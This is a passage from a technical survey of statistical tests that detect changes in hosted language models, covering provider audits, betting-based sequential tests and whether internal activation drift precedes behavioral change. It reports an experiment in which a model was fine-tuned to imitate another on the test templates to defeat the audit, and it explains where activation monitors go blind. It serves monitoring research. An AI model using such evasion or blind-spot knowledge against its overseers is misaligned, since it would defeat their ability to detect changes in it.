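These differences may explain why *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports much worse results for the same test. The test's power against quantization of smaller models stayed below 20 percent and was usually close to the false alarm rate.

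A test's power can depend heavily on the choice of prompts. In one set of experiments, Gao and colleagues changed only the language of the Wikipedia passages. Power to detect 8-bit weights was 11 percent with English passages, 24 percent with Russian, 27 percent with German, and 100 percent with French or Spanish. A mixture of all five languages gave 79 percent. An auditor rarely knows in advance which prompts will reveal a change, so a varied set is safer.

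The test can detect a change in a model even when the prompts are unrelated to the subject of that change. After 42 steps of fine-tuning on computer code, it already distinguished the model from its parent more than half the time when the prompts were Wikipedia passages.

### An audit of 31 services

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 services from nine companies that offered Llama models. A service failed if the test rejected both the published weights and a 16-bit version of them, at the 1 percent level, in at least half of ten repetitions. They required both rejections so that a service would not fail merely because it used a different number format.

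Eleven services failed, including all four from Amazon and all four from Perplexity. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Measured by MMD, the outputs of Perplexity's Llama-3 8B were about as far from those of Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo's outputs were. Perplexity's outputs also varied less than those of Meta's weights, so a different sampling setting may account for part of the distance.

The 20 services that passed may still have differed from the reference. Many services return text without marking the tokens, so the audit had to compare answers character by character, which reduced its power. The requirement to reject both versions reduced its power further. For Llama-3 8B, this procedure always detected 4-bit weights but never detected 8-bit weights.

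A rejection does not show whether the service has become worse. On a set of programming tasks, larger MMD values tended to go with larger differences in accuracy ($R^2 = 0.39$), but some differing services were more accurate than the reference. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* also found large MMD values between copies of the same model at reputable providers and attributed them to differences in the software that runs the model.

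### Log-probabilities

Some services return the log-probabilities of the most likely next tokens along with the answer. These are much more informative than the tokens themselves. Suppose a change in the weights raises the probability of some token from 0.50 to 0.52. An auditor using only sampled tokens needs nearly 10,000 answers at each date to detect this with 80 percent power. The same change raises the log-probability by 0.039. If server noise makes the log-probability vary with a standard deviation of 0.02, that rise is more than four standard errors with just ten readings at each date.

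Chauvin and colleagues, whose permutation test uses these numbers, measured the advantage on 58 modified versions of each of five models. They modified the models by full fine-tuning, LoRA fine-tuning, adding random noise to the weights, and deleting some weights. They compared three tests by AUC and by the cost of running each one hourly for a year at GPT-4.1 prices.

| What the test compares | AUC | Cost per year |
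|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Text, with the Hamming MMD | 0.670 | $146 |

The log-probability test could detect a single step of full fine-tuning. All three tests were less sensitive to LoRA fine-tuning, probably because its updates are small. In the smallest model, one LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than one step of full fine-tuning did.

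The main limitation is access to log-probabilities. Only 23 percent of the services that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, returned them. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. None of the companies they contacted confirmed a change, so it is unknown how many of the 37 were false alarms.

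### Prompts where two tokens nearly tie

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* achieves similar sensitivity from tokens alone by choosing the prompts carefully. It relies on the *temperature* $\tau$, a setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is. If only two tokens are plausible and the model's raw scores for them differ by $\Delta$, the probability of the higher-scoring token is

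$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta/\tau}}.$$

At a temperature of 0.1, a change in the weights that raises $\Delta$ by 0.2 moves the probability from 50 to 88 percent if the tokens were tied, which a few answers can reveal. If $\Delta$ was already 2, the probability is above 99.99 percent before and after, and the change is practically undetectable. As the temperature approaches zero, the strength of the signal grows without limit for nearly every small change in the weights if the tokens were tied, and vanishes if they weren't.

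The method finds such prompts by sending many very short inputs three times each at temperature 0 and keeping those that produce more than one first token. Exact ties should almost never occur, but rounding and server noise make near-ties behave like ties. The search succeeded on about three quarters of 131 services. With five prompts and three new answers to each, the test had an AUC of 0.9 on modified models, compared with 0.61 for the Hamming MMD at the same cost of $2.20 a year.

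The method also found eight lasting changes in 53 services over 23 days. A public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the provider had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different 14-billion-parameter model. That confirmed change is better evidence than the unconfirmed detections from log-probabilities, but it is a single case and a very large change.

Prompts that produce a near-tie in one model are hardly more likely than other prompts to produce one in a different model, so the auditor has to repeat the search for each model. The auditor also can't tell what has changed from the first token of an answer to a meaningless prompt.

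### An agent's choice of tools

A language model that works as an agent often answers with a tool call, a structured request to a program such as a calendar or an email service. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) test which tool a model chooses when several would do the same job. In one template, they ask the model to schedule a team meeting and offer it four calendar tools with different names but identical descriptions. They shuffle the tools for every request so that a preference for the first one listed does not affect the result. They count a missing or incorrect tool call as a further outcome.

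With only a handful of outcomes, identical responses are common, so the equality kernel works well. Let $p_a$ and $q_a$ be the shares of old and new calls that choose tool $a$. The average similarity between two old calls is the probability that they match, $\sum_a p_a^2$. For two new calls it is $\sum_a q_a^2$, and for one of each it is $\sum_a p_a q_a$. The squared MMD is therefore

$$\sum_a p_a^2 + \sum_a q_a^2 - 2\sum_a p_a q_a = \sum_a (p_a - q_a)^2,$$

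the squared distance between the two frequency tables. Suppose a model makes 50 calls at each date:

| Tool | Old calls | New calls | Squared difference in shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| create_event | 35 (70%) | 20 (40%) | 0.09 |
| schedule_meeting | 10 (20%) | 20 (40%) | 0.04 |
| add_event | 5 (10%) | 10 (20%) | 0.01 |

The squared MMD is 0.14, and computing it from the similarities gives the same number, $0.54 + 0.36 - 2 \times 0.38$. Randomly relabeling these 100 calls would give about 0.02 on average, so 0.14 is unusually large. With the same shares but only ten calls at each date, the average would be about 0.12, and 0.14 would not be unusual. Wang and colleagues sum these distances over 20 templates, up to a constant factor, and shuffle the labels separately within each template.

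One experiment compared 36 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using 50 calls per template. The test distinguished all 630 pairs of different models and raised no false alarms when it compared a model with itself. The Hamming MMD did equally well, so these pairs were too easy to show an advantage for either test.

At smaller request budgets, the test worked better with more calls on each of fewer templates. It distinguished 98.9 percent of the pairs with 25 calls on each of ten templates (250 requests), but only 68.6 percent with five calls on each of 60 templates (300 requests), presumably because five calls give a very rough estimate of a model's preferences.

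### When the service changes but the model does not

Companies often add their own system prompt to a customer's request, which can greatly change the wording of the answer. Wang and colleagues tested this on five models with unchanged weights, adding a system prompt that was blank, short or about 50 tokens long. The Hamming MMD indicated a different model in 10 of the 15 cases, an MMD test on embedded answers in three, and the tool test in one. Wang and colleagues adapted the embedding test from LLMmap, which uses a service's answers to eight prompts to identify which of 42 known model versions is behind it.

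Whether a test should ignore system prompts depends on what the auditor wants to know. For an auditor checking whether a reseller has swapped the model, an alarm caused by a system prompt is a false alarm. But a user checking whether the service behaves as before may want to detect a changed system prompt. In three incidents in 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok ran with altered system prompts for users on the social network X. The tool test could easily have missed such changes.

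A test can be sensitive to the system prompt even when answers are restricted to a few categories. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask models to pick a letter, number or color and compare the resulting frequencies. With five such prompts and 250 requests, costing 0.3 to 4.8 cents, their test usually detected when one model had been substituted for another. But even minor changes to the system prompt or sampling settings made it reject the null hypothesis for some models whose weights had not changed.

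A company may also replace a model for only some requests. If a share $\rho$ of the answers comes from another model, the mean embedding moves only that share of the way toward the other model's. The squared MMD is then $\rho^2$ times as large as it would be under full replacement, so replacing 10 percent of answers gives a squared MMD only 1 percent as large. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, a service presented as GPT-4o sent some requests to the cheaper GPT-4o mini. The tool test detected this when 60 percent of requests went to GPT-4o mini but not when 50 percent did.

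*API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual answers that the claimed model would be unlikely to write, which requires access to that model's weights. For each token it computes the surprisal $s_t$, the negative log-probability under the claimed model. It then scores the whole answer by

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}},$$

where $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the mean and variance that $s_t$ would have if the claimed model had written the token. Different sampling settings shift the scores of all answers together, so the method first picks the temperature that brings their sum closest to zero. It then counts the answers with $z > 3$ and raises an alarm if there are more than the claimed model produces under a range of legitimate settings.

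With 200 requests, the false alarm rate was at most 6.9 percent on each of 26 services believed to be honest. When 10 percent of the answers came from another model, the method detected the substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings. With its threshold raised to tolerate the same range of settings, an adapted Hamming MMD never detected the substitution in the two combinations tested. *API-TAIL* also never detected an older Qwen model served from its developer's platform under default settings, even with 400 requests.

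### Choosing what to compare

The request counts in the table are typical for these tests, but they can't be used to rank the methods because each count comes from a test against a different kind of change.

| What the test compares | What a change in it can reveal | New requests per test |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Wording, format and content | 250, with up to 50 tokens each |
| Embedded text | Whatever the encoder registers, often topic and style | 8 for LLMmap, to choose among known versions |
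| Log-probabilities | Almost any change in the weights, software or system prompt | 10, with one token each |
| First tokens at near-ties | The same, but without detail | 15, after a search for suitable prompts |
| Tool choices | A different model or changed habits as an agent | 500 to 1,000 |

Log-probabilities, where available, are the best choice for an operator who wants to know whether anything has changed, and near-ties are a good substitute elsewhere. Neither shows whether the change matters to users. Chauvin and colleagues therefore suggest running one of these lightweight tests often and following an alarm with a more thorough test. Frequent tests also need a correction for repeated testing.

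All these methods assume that the service treats test prompts like any other prompts. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to imitate a larger model's tool choices on 48 templates. Their test no longer distinguished the two models on those templates ($p = 1.00$), but it still did on 12 new ones ($p = 0.013$). An auditor who suspects deliberate evasion should therefore keep some prompts secret and replace them regularly.

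## Repeated testing and how much change to tolerate

A two-sample test controls the false alarm rate of a single comparison, but a monitor makes a new comparison every day. If nothing changes and each daily test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 independent tests is $1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 0.79$.

One fix is a Bonferroni correction, which tests each day at $0.05/30$, or about 0.17 percent. This reduces power. If an uncorrected one-sided test would detect a shift 80 percent of the time, the corrected one detects it about 33 percent of the time. The operator also has to choose the number of tests in advance, but a monitor may have no planned end.

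Repeatedly testing a growing sample causes the same problem. Someone who tests a normal mean at the 5 percent level after each of ten equal batches has about a 19 percent chance of a false alarm, and a false alarm is eventually certain if the testing never stops. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (Xu, Liu and Sutherland, 2026) gives the example of a drug trial that finds nothing with 100 participants and tests again a month later with 200. The second test is not valid at its nominal level, even if all its data are new.

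### Testing by betting

A *sequential test* lets the analyst look at the result after every observation. Many recent ones measure evidence by the wealth of an imaginary bettor who bets that the two samples differ. In the version by Shekhar and Ramdas (2021), in *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting*, the bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and repeats three steps:

1. Using only past data, choose a function $f_t$ with values between −1/2 and 1/2 that should be higher on old points than on new ones, and a share $\lambda_t$ of the wealth to stake.
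2. Observe one old point $x_t$ and one new point $y_t$.
3. Update the wealth to $W_t = W_{t-1}\big(1 + \lambda_t\,[f_t(x_t) - f_t(y_t)]\big)$.

If $P = Q$, then $f_t(x_t)$ and $f_t(y_t)$ have the same average, so the expected factor is 1 whatever the bettor chose. No strategy can make money on average. *Ville's inequality* turns this into a bound that holds at all times together:

$$\Pr\big(W_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } t\big) \le \alpha.$$

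To see why, suppose the bettor stops on reaching a wealth of 20. Under this rule, the expected wealth is still at most 1, and wealth is never negative, so the chance of reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. A test at the 5 percent level therefore rejects as soon as wealth reaches 20. The analyst can check the wealth after every observation and stop early or carry on, without correcting for the number of checks.

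When the samples differ, a good $f_t$ increases wealth on average. If $f_t(x_t) = 0.3$, $f_t(y_t) = -0.2$ and the stake is 0.4, wealth grows by a factor of 1.2, and 17 such rounds in a row would take it past 20. Shekhar and Ramdas use an estimate of MMD's witness function as $f_t$. Their test stops early when the difference is large, and halving the MMD roughly quadruples the number of observations needed. The test needs no shuffling, because the threshold is always $1/\alpha$.

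Podkopaev and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential Predictive Two-Sample and Independence Testing*, bet on a classifier's guesses. In the simplest version, the classifier guesses whether the next point is old or new, and the bettor wins the stake if the guess is right and loses it otherwise. If 55 percent of the guesses are right, the best stake is 10 percent of the wealth, which then grows by about 0.5 percent per guess and reaches 20 times its starting value after about 600 guesses. At 70 percent accuracy, this takes about 36 guesses. Another version scales the payoff by the classifier's confidence. Each point joins the training data once the bet on it is settled, so the analyst doesn't need a held-out set.

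Both methods remain valid when the data change over time, provided that under the null hypothesis old and new data have the same distribution at each moment. An operator could meet this condition by sending every live prompt to both the old and the new version of a model. If users' topics change, they change for both versions, so the bets stay fair.

Two papers from November 2026 improve the bets. Xu and colleagues observe that common staking rules are based on the bettor's actual earnings, including those from early rounds when $f_t$ was a poor guess. They instead compute what the current function would have earned on each past pair if that pair had been left out when fitting it. They also keep stakes small while data are scarce. On four problems, the method did as well as its competitors or better, and in some cases its power was more than 5 percentage points higher than that of two common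 staking rules. The data closest to activations were an image network's features for two photograph collections.

Ramdas (2026), in *Log-optimal two-sample testing by betting*, derives the fastest possible growth. With $M$ the equal mixture of $P$ and $Q$, the logarithm of wealth cannot grow in the long run by more than

$$\mathrm{KL}(P,M) + \mathrm{KL}(Q,M)$$

per pair of points, and the paper constructs tests that reach this rate. For two normal distributions with variance 1 and means a small distance $\delta$ apart, the rate is about $\delta^2/4$. A shift of 0.2 standard deviations then takes about 300 pairs to detect at the 5 percent level, and a shift of 0.05 about 4,800. If old data are plentiful, the rate per new point rises to $\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)$, here $\delta^2/2$, so the operator needs only half as many new points. These bets assume that the two points in a pair are independent.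 Two models' answers to the same prompt are not, and for such cases Ramdas gives a separate version.

### Delay and false alarms

Betting tests can be slow to detect a change that comes late. If a model stays the same for a year, the bettor may lose most of the initial wealth. If wealth has fallen to 0.01, it has to grow 2,000-fold after the change to raise an alarm. A *cumulative sum* method avoids this by resetting the evidence to zero whenever it becomes negative. The classical version adds up the log likelihood ratio of each new observation and raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold $h$, but it requires knowing the distributions before and after the change.

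Flynn and Yoo (2019), in *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm*, replace the likelihood ratio with an estimate of squared MMD. After every second observation, the method takes the two latest points $x_1, x_2$, draws two points $y_1, y_2$ from a stored reference sample, and computes

$$v = k(x_1,x_2) + k(y_1,y_2) - k(x_1,y_2) - k(x_2,y_1) - \delta, \qquad Z \leftarrow \max(0,\, Z + v).$$

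The four kernel terms together form Gretton and colleagues' fast estimate, which averages zero before the change and $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ after it. Subtracting a small constant $\delta$ (which no longer denotes the shift in means) makes the sum fall back toward zero before a change. After a change, the sum climbs only if $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ exceeds $\delta$, so $\delta$ also sets the smallest change the method can reliably detect.

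For such methods the usual measure of false alarms is the average time until one occurs. (For a daily test at the 5 percent level, that is 20 days.) With a kernel whose largest value is 1, Flynn and Yoo prove that

$$\text{time to false alarm} \ge 2\left(1+\frac{\delta}{4}\right)^{h/4}, \qquad \text{delay} \le \frac{2h}{\mathrm{MMD}^2-\delta} + \frac{8}{(\mathrm{MMD}^2-\delta)^2}.$$

Raising $h$ lengthens the delay in proportion but makes false alarms exponentially rarer. By these bounds, each tenfold increase in the time between false alarms adds the same number of observations to the delay.

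However, the bounds are much too loose for choosing $h$. With Flynn and Yoo's illustrative values, guaranteeing 10,000 observations between false alarms gives a delay bound of about 16,000. Real delays are far shorter. In one simulated run, the variance of the data rose from 1 to 4, and the kernel method raised an alarm 25 observations later. The classical method, which was given both distributions, took 12 observations. An operator would do better to set $h$ by running the method on data from an unchanged model.

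*Change Detection in Probability Flow ODE* (Kraevskiy and Prokhorov, 2026) sets a limit on false alarms and then finds the matching threshold by simulation. The method computes MMD over windows of 25 observations and adds up the evidence for a change at every possible time. With a false alarm limit of 5 percent over 175 windows, it raised the alarm 15 to 20 observations after each of three changes in two-dimensional data. Each case was run only once, so the results illustrate the method but are weak evidence of how well it performs.

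### The choice of baseline

The kernel cumulative sum compares new data with a fixed reference. Other monitors use a *rolling baseline*, comparing each window of data with the one before. The difference matters when drift is slow.

Suppose a developer updates a model 40 times, and each update raises some average score by 0.05 standard deviations. The monitor scores 200 conversations after each update. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of $\sqrt{2/200} = 0.1$ standard deviations.

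| | Real shift (standard deviations) | Expected signal (standard errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Each update against the previous one | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 10th update against the original | 0.5 | 5 |
| 40th update against the original | 2 | 20 |

With a Bonferroni correction for 40 one-sided tests, the threshold is about 3 standard errors. Each comparison with the previous window then has a 0.6 percent chance of detecting the shift, and the 40 together have roughly a 20 percent chance of raising at least one alarm. The comparison with the original has about a 98 percent chance of detecting the drift at the tenth update.

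The rolling monitor has collected the same data but uses them badly. If it added up the 40 signed differences between consecutive averages, the intermediate averages would cancel, leaving the last average minus the first. MMD values don't cancel this way because they have no sign, so a model that drifts steadily in one direction and a model that moves back and forth can give the same sum.

*Online Drift Detection with Maximum Concept Discrepancy* (Wan, Liang and Yoon, 2024) compares adjacent windows using a neural network that keeps training as data arrive. On simulated data with one type of sudden change, the method found every change without a false alarm. On slow incremental drift, 99 percent of its alarms were correct, but its F1 score was only 0.44, which means it found only about three in ten drifting windows. One would expect this pattern from a rolling baseline, but the experiment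 doesn't isolate the cause, and the network's constant adaptation to recent data could also make it miss slow drift.

With a fixed baseline, every comparison uses the same reference sample, so if that sample's average happens to be too low, the error affects every later test. A larger reference sample reduces this risk. After an intended change, every comparison with the original baseline will raise an alarm, so the operator needs a new one. It seems best to reset the baseline only after someone has examined and approved a version, and to keep the rolling comparison to identify when sudden changes happened.

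### When exact equality is the wrong null hypothesis

$P = Q$ is a sensible null hypothesis for a hosted model that is supposed to stay the same. It is almost always false for activations after an update, because nearly any fine-tuning changes them, and a large enough sample will reveal even a trivial change. Suppose an update moves a score by 0.01 standard deviations, which is unlikely to matter. A one-sided test at the 5 percent level rejects 6 percent of the time with 200 points per sample and 94 percent of the time with 200,000, so the result depends mostly on how much data the operator collected. Sequential tests make this worse, because they provably reject eventually if there is any difference at all.

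A test can allow for some change by setting a *tolerance* $\varepsilon$ and using the null hypothesis $D(P,Q) \le \varepsilon$ for some distance $D$. Rejecting this hypothesis shows that the change is larger than the tolerance. Showing that it is smaller requires an *equivalence test*, such as the one in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, where the null hypothesis is that the change is at least $\varepsilon$. Suppose the tolerance is 0.2 standard deviations and the estimated shift is 0.12. With a standard error of 0.1, neither test rejects, so the data don't settle whether the shift is within the tolerance. With a standard error of 0.03, the equivalence test rejects, which is good evidence that the shift is below 0.2. A monitor that must avoid needless alarms can use a tolerance test, but certifying an update calls for an equivalence test. Both tests should compare the current model with the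 approved version, not the previous update, because 40 updates that each stay within $\varepsilon$ of the last can add up to a change of $40\varepsilon$.

Choosing $\varepsilon$ is difficult because an operator can interpret an increase of one percentage point in toxic answers, but not an MMD of 0.03 between activations. The alternatives measure ordinary change instead of requiring someone to specify an acceptable amount.

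One yardstick is the spread between training seeds. The developer repeats the same training several times with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples, and checks whether the new model lies farther from these runs than they lie from one another. Ding and colleagues used this yardstick for BERT, and Kaplan measured seed-to-seed variation in fine-tuned models. It takes a lot of compute, since a single new model can't reach a p-value of 0.05 with fewer than 19 reference runs. It also can't reveal a fault in the training recipe, because all the runs share it. If the training data make every run harmful, for example, the new model will look normal among them.

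A matched benign control addresses that fault by changing the data and keeping the rest of the training the same. In Nghiem and colleagues' experiment, harmless stories moved Llama's trait scores 72 percent as far as reckless ones did, so a test of exact equality would have rejected in both cases. The control shows how much of a shift comes from fine-tuning itself. It works only as well as the datasets are matched, because any difference in style or length between them will look like an effect of the harmful content. The operator still needs several control runs with different seeds to measure how much the results vary.

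For activations, the matched control seems the best choice when the operator can train models, because it comes closest to testing whether an update did something that ordinary training would not. A tolerance works better for behavior scores, which have understandable units, and for outside auditors, who can't retrain the model.

### An audit with a tolerance

Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICLR, combine a tolerance with testing by betting. Their test needs only a model's answers and a function that gives each answer a score between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. It sends each prompt to both the approved model and the current one, which gives two scores, $b$ and $b'$. A small neural network $\phi$, trained on all earlier scores, serves as the bettor's function, and each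 prompt multiplies the wealth by

$$\frac{1 + \phi(b) - \phi(b')}{e^{\varepsilon}}.$$

The distance between the models is the largest difference in average output, $\mathbb{E}[\phi(b)] - \mathbb{E}[\phi(b')]$, that any network $\phi$ in the chosen class can achieve, with outputs strictly between −1/2 and 1/2. If this distance is at most $\varepsilon$, the expected factor is at most $(1+\varepsilon)/e^{\varepsilon}$, which is never above 1. If the test rejects when the wealth reaches 20, Ville's inequality then guarantees a false alarm rate of at most 5 percent at any stopping time.

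The test is reliable against false alarms, but it can miss changes well above the stated limit. Its guarantee of detection requires the average logarithm of the factor to be positive. A distance above $\varepsilon$ doesn't ensure this, because losses reduce a logarithm more than equal gains raise it. Suppose answers score either 0 or 1, with independent scores for the two models, and the share scoring 1 falls from 55 to 45 percent. The distance is then almost 0.1, but the best network makes the logarithm of wealth grow by only about 0.01 per prompt before the division by $e^{\varepsilon}$. With a tolerance of 0.05, the bettor would lose money steadily although the distance is nearly twice the tolerance.

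In their main experiment, Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B by fine-tuning them on unsafe answers, and saved ten checkpoints of each. They set the tolerance to zero and tested each checkpoint 48 times, with up to 2,000 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text. The test detected the change almost 80 percent of the time even for the Llama checkpoints closest to the original, and it needed fewer prompts for more distant checkpoints. When they compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds to generate the text, the false alarm rate stayed below 5 percent over 4,000 prompts.

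They also compared the betting test with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test repeated after every 25 prompts on all the data so far. The repeated test raised a false alarm in 2 of 24 runs for each of two models and in none for the third. The betting test raised a false alarm in 1 of 24 runs for one of those two models and in none for the others. These counts are too small to show much. The repeated test probably raised fewer false alarms than theory predicts because both samples used the same prompts, which makes an unpaired test conservative.

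**Unrelated fine-tuning.** Richter and colleagues then trained Llama 3 on five groups of ordinary tasks and checked whether its toxicity had changed. They set the tolerance to 0.0038, the distance that a change in sampling settings produced in the original model. With up to 4,000 prompts, the test detected a change in all five models in every run. Training on a group of tasks that included describing code and detecting stereotypes increased toxicity the most, by more than in a model deliberately trained to refuse less. The detection rate correctly fell as they raised the tolerance toward each model's estimated distance.

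In the translation experiment, the tolerance was the distance between a model with and without a few examples in its prompt. For Llama 3 8B this was 0.0072, and the test distinguished the model from Aya-23-8B, a much better translator, in nearly all of 32 runs after only 100 prompts. Examples made a far larger difference to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, which raised the tolerance to 0.0604. Largely because of this higher tolerance, the test found no difference above it between that model and Aya-23-35B in ten runs of up to 600 prompts. Aya's average translation score was about 50 percent higher than Llama's without examples, but adding examples raised Llama's score by almost as much.

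The paper gives a summary figure of "hundreds of prompts", each answered by both models. This takes little compute compared with a full evaluation, but the number depends heavily on the size of the change and on the tolerance. The tolerance also has no fixed scale. For two of the fine-tuned checkpoints, the estimated distance kept rising as the network received more data, until the dataset ran out. An operator should therefore estimate the tolerance $\varepsilon$ with about as much data as the test itself will use.

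Richter and colleagues note that the test is not designed for changes confined to rare inputs, such as a backdoor that one phrase triggers. The test also needs a usable score, though not a precise one, since adding random noise to the toxicity scores slowed detection but did not change the eventual detection rate. The method does not require the score to come from the text, so a probe score rescaled to between 0 and 1 would also work if the probe still measures the same property after the update.

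## Whether internal drift comes earlier in training than behavioral change

A monitor that rarely raises false alarms and allows for ordinary change is still useless as an early warning if it raises the alarm only after the model's answers have changed. Lead time has to be measured within one training run. If an internal alarm comes at step 40 and behavior changes measurably at step 60, the lead time is 20 steps.

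### The argument for early warning

The argument that internal tests should give early warning has three premises:

1. A model computes its outputs from its activations.
2. So its outputs can't change unless its activations change.
3. Internal changes build up gradually, and the outputs change visibly only when the build-up passes some threshold.

The first premise is true by construction. To examine the second, split the model at the monitored layer. The layers up to that point turn a prompt into activations $h$, and the later layers turn $h$ into next-token probabilities $g(h)$. If $g$ stays the same, the second premise holds, and there is even a bound:

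$$\mathrm{TV}(\text{old outputs}, \text{new outputs}) \le \mathrm{TV}(\text{old activations}, \text{new activations}),$$

where TV is the total variation distance. The outputs can't differ more than the activations, because anyone who has the activations and $g$ can generate the outputs from them.

The bound requires $h$ to include the activations at every token, since later attention layers read all of them, but many monitors read only the last token. The bound also describes how much the distributions differ, not how well a test detects the difference. In thousands of dimensions, a test on activations can have less power than a test on one well-chosen score of the answers, so it may detect the change later even though the activations differ more.

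The second premise implies only that activations change no later than outputs, so any lead must come from the third. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer with probability $1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$, where $\Delta$ starts at −6 and training raises it by 0.1 per step. The probability is 0.25 percent at the start, 0.7 percent after 10 steps, 1.8 percent after 20 and 4.7 percent after 30, and it passes 6 percent at step 33. At step 10, $\Delta$ has moved nearly a third of the way to its value at step 33, but a test with 72 questions would still find a harmful answer less than half the time. A monitor that reads $\Delta$ from the activations could therefore have a lead of 20 steps or more.

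Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026), in *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, describe a real case of this pattern. They fine-tuned five small models to complete sentences where the right word has a close rival, such as "shame" and "guilt". A score that combines the model's probabilities with the similarity of the words' embeddings sometimes jumped within a single training step. It also jumped when the embeddings were frozen, so changes in them can't be the cause. Prakash and Dontabhaktuni attribute the jumps to the softmax function, which turns raw scores into probabilities. The gap between the two words' raw scores grows slowly while the probabilities barely move, and then the probabilities change quickly. The study shows that such a build-up can happen, but it used only ten hand-picked sentences, so it can't establish how often.

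In both cases, though, the build-up can be seen without activations. In the example, the log-probability of the harmful answer rises by about 1 in the first ten steps, so anyone who can read log-probabilities could notice the change just as early. Activations therefore reveal the change earlier than sampled answers do, but no earlier than log-probabilities. An early change is also useful as a warning only if it differs from the changes that harmless training causes. In the control runs of Nghiem and colleagues, harmless stories also moved the trait scores a long way.

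### When later layers change how they read the activations

The second premise fails if fine-tuning changes $g$. Suppose a prompt gives the activation $(2, 1)$ at the monitored layer, and the later layers compute $h_1 - h_2 = 1$, which gives the model a 73 percent probability of refusing. Fine-tuning changes the later weights so that they compute $h_1 - 3h_2 = -1$, and the probability of refusing falls to 27 percent. The monitored activation is still $(2, 1)$, so MMD, a classifier and a probe would compare identical samples, however many prompts the operator collected.

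If a developer freezes the lower half of a model to save memory and the monitor reads a layer in that half, any behavioral change from training will occur without drift at the monitored layer. Usually training adjusts layers on both sides of the monitored one, and how much of the behavioral change comes from each side has to be measured. Nghiem and colleagues read layer 14 in Llama and Mistral, 16 in Qwen and 21 in Gemma, all near the middle of the model, so a large part of each network could change without affecting their monitor.

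Monitoring the last layer mostly avoids the problem of behavior changing while the monitored activations stay the same. Only the output matrix comes after that layer, and LoRA fine-tuning usually doesn't change that matrix. When the matrix is unchanged, the next-token probabilities for a prompt can't change unless the last layer's activation does. But the last layer is also the closest to the outputs, so drift there probably gives less advance warning of a change in behavior.

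### Fast behavior and slow representations

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, found a case where behavior changed long before one kind of internal structure did. They trained small transformers on an artificial grammar. Each sequence starts as one symbol, which expands into two symbols, and so on for four levels until there are 16 tokens. In the main experiment every symbol had six interchangeable expansions. Luo and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on sequences that used only three of the six, and tracked two things:

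- **Behavior:** how often the model's own sequences used a deleted expansion.
- **Representation:** how similar the last layer's activations were for two inputs that differed only in that one contained a deleted expansion where the other had a permitted one with the same meaning.

The model's use of the deleted expansions quickly fell from one half to nearly zero. The similarity stayed close to 1 and began to fall only after orders of magnitude more steps. In between, the model hardly ever wrote the deleted expansions but could still interpret them in its input and predict what came next.

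The two changes also depend differently on the learning rate $\eta$:

$$t_{\text{behavior}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{representation}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta^2}.$$

The Adam optimizer moves each weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$ per step. After $t$ steps, a weight has moved about $\eta t$ if the updates keep pointing the same way, but only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$ if their signs vary at random. Moving a fixed distance therefore takes a number of steps proportional to $1/\eta$ in the first case and $1/\eta^2$ in the second. With a learning rate ten times lower, the behavior takes 10 times as many steps to change and the representation 100 times as many. The measured curves matched these predictions over a tenfold range of learning rates.

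This suggests that a steady push from the training data suppresses the behavior, while accumulated noise erodes the representation. To check, Luo and colleagues changed the training objective to exclude tokens the model had already suppressed. The suppression then stopped at a small nonzero level, but the representation decayed along the same curve as before. A penalty for moving away from the original weights could preserve the representation without slowing the change in behavior.

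Luo and colleagues also trained an 8-layer transformer on English and French text and then fine-tuned it on English alone. Its French output stopped well before step 100. To measure its representation of French, they compared its activations for French sentences with those for the same sentences with their tokens shuffled. The two sets of activations became much more alike only after step 100, a sign that the representation was degrading. The model recovered French immediately if French returned to the training data before that point, but relearned it much less easily if French returned later. An English–Turkish model behaved similarly, but in two Qwen coding models they found this delay between the change in output and the change in activations only in limited cases.

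A two-sample test between checkpoints could have detected drift in these models early, even if the similarity measure changed late. The similarity measure compares two inputs within one model, whereas a drift test compares one model with another. If fine-tuning moves the activations of both inputs in the same way, they stay similar to each other even though both have changed. The weights were changing from the start of fine-tuning, and the activations probably changed with them.

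The results are a stronger warning about monitors that check whether a model still represents something. A linear probe for the symbol behind an expansion gave the same result as the similarity measure, so an operator waiting for it to fail would still have been waiting long after the behavior disappeared. However, the experiments concern the loss of an old behavior, and the timing may differ when a model learns a new one.

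### Lead times for emergent misalignment

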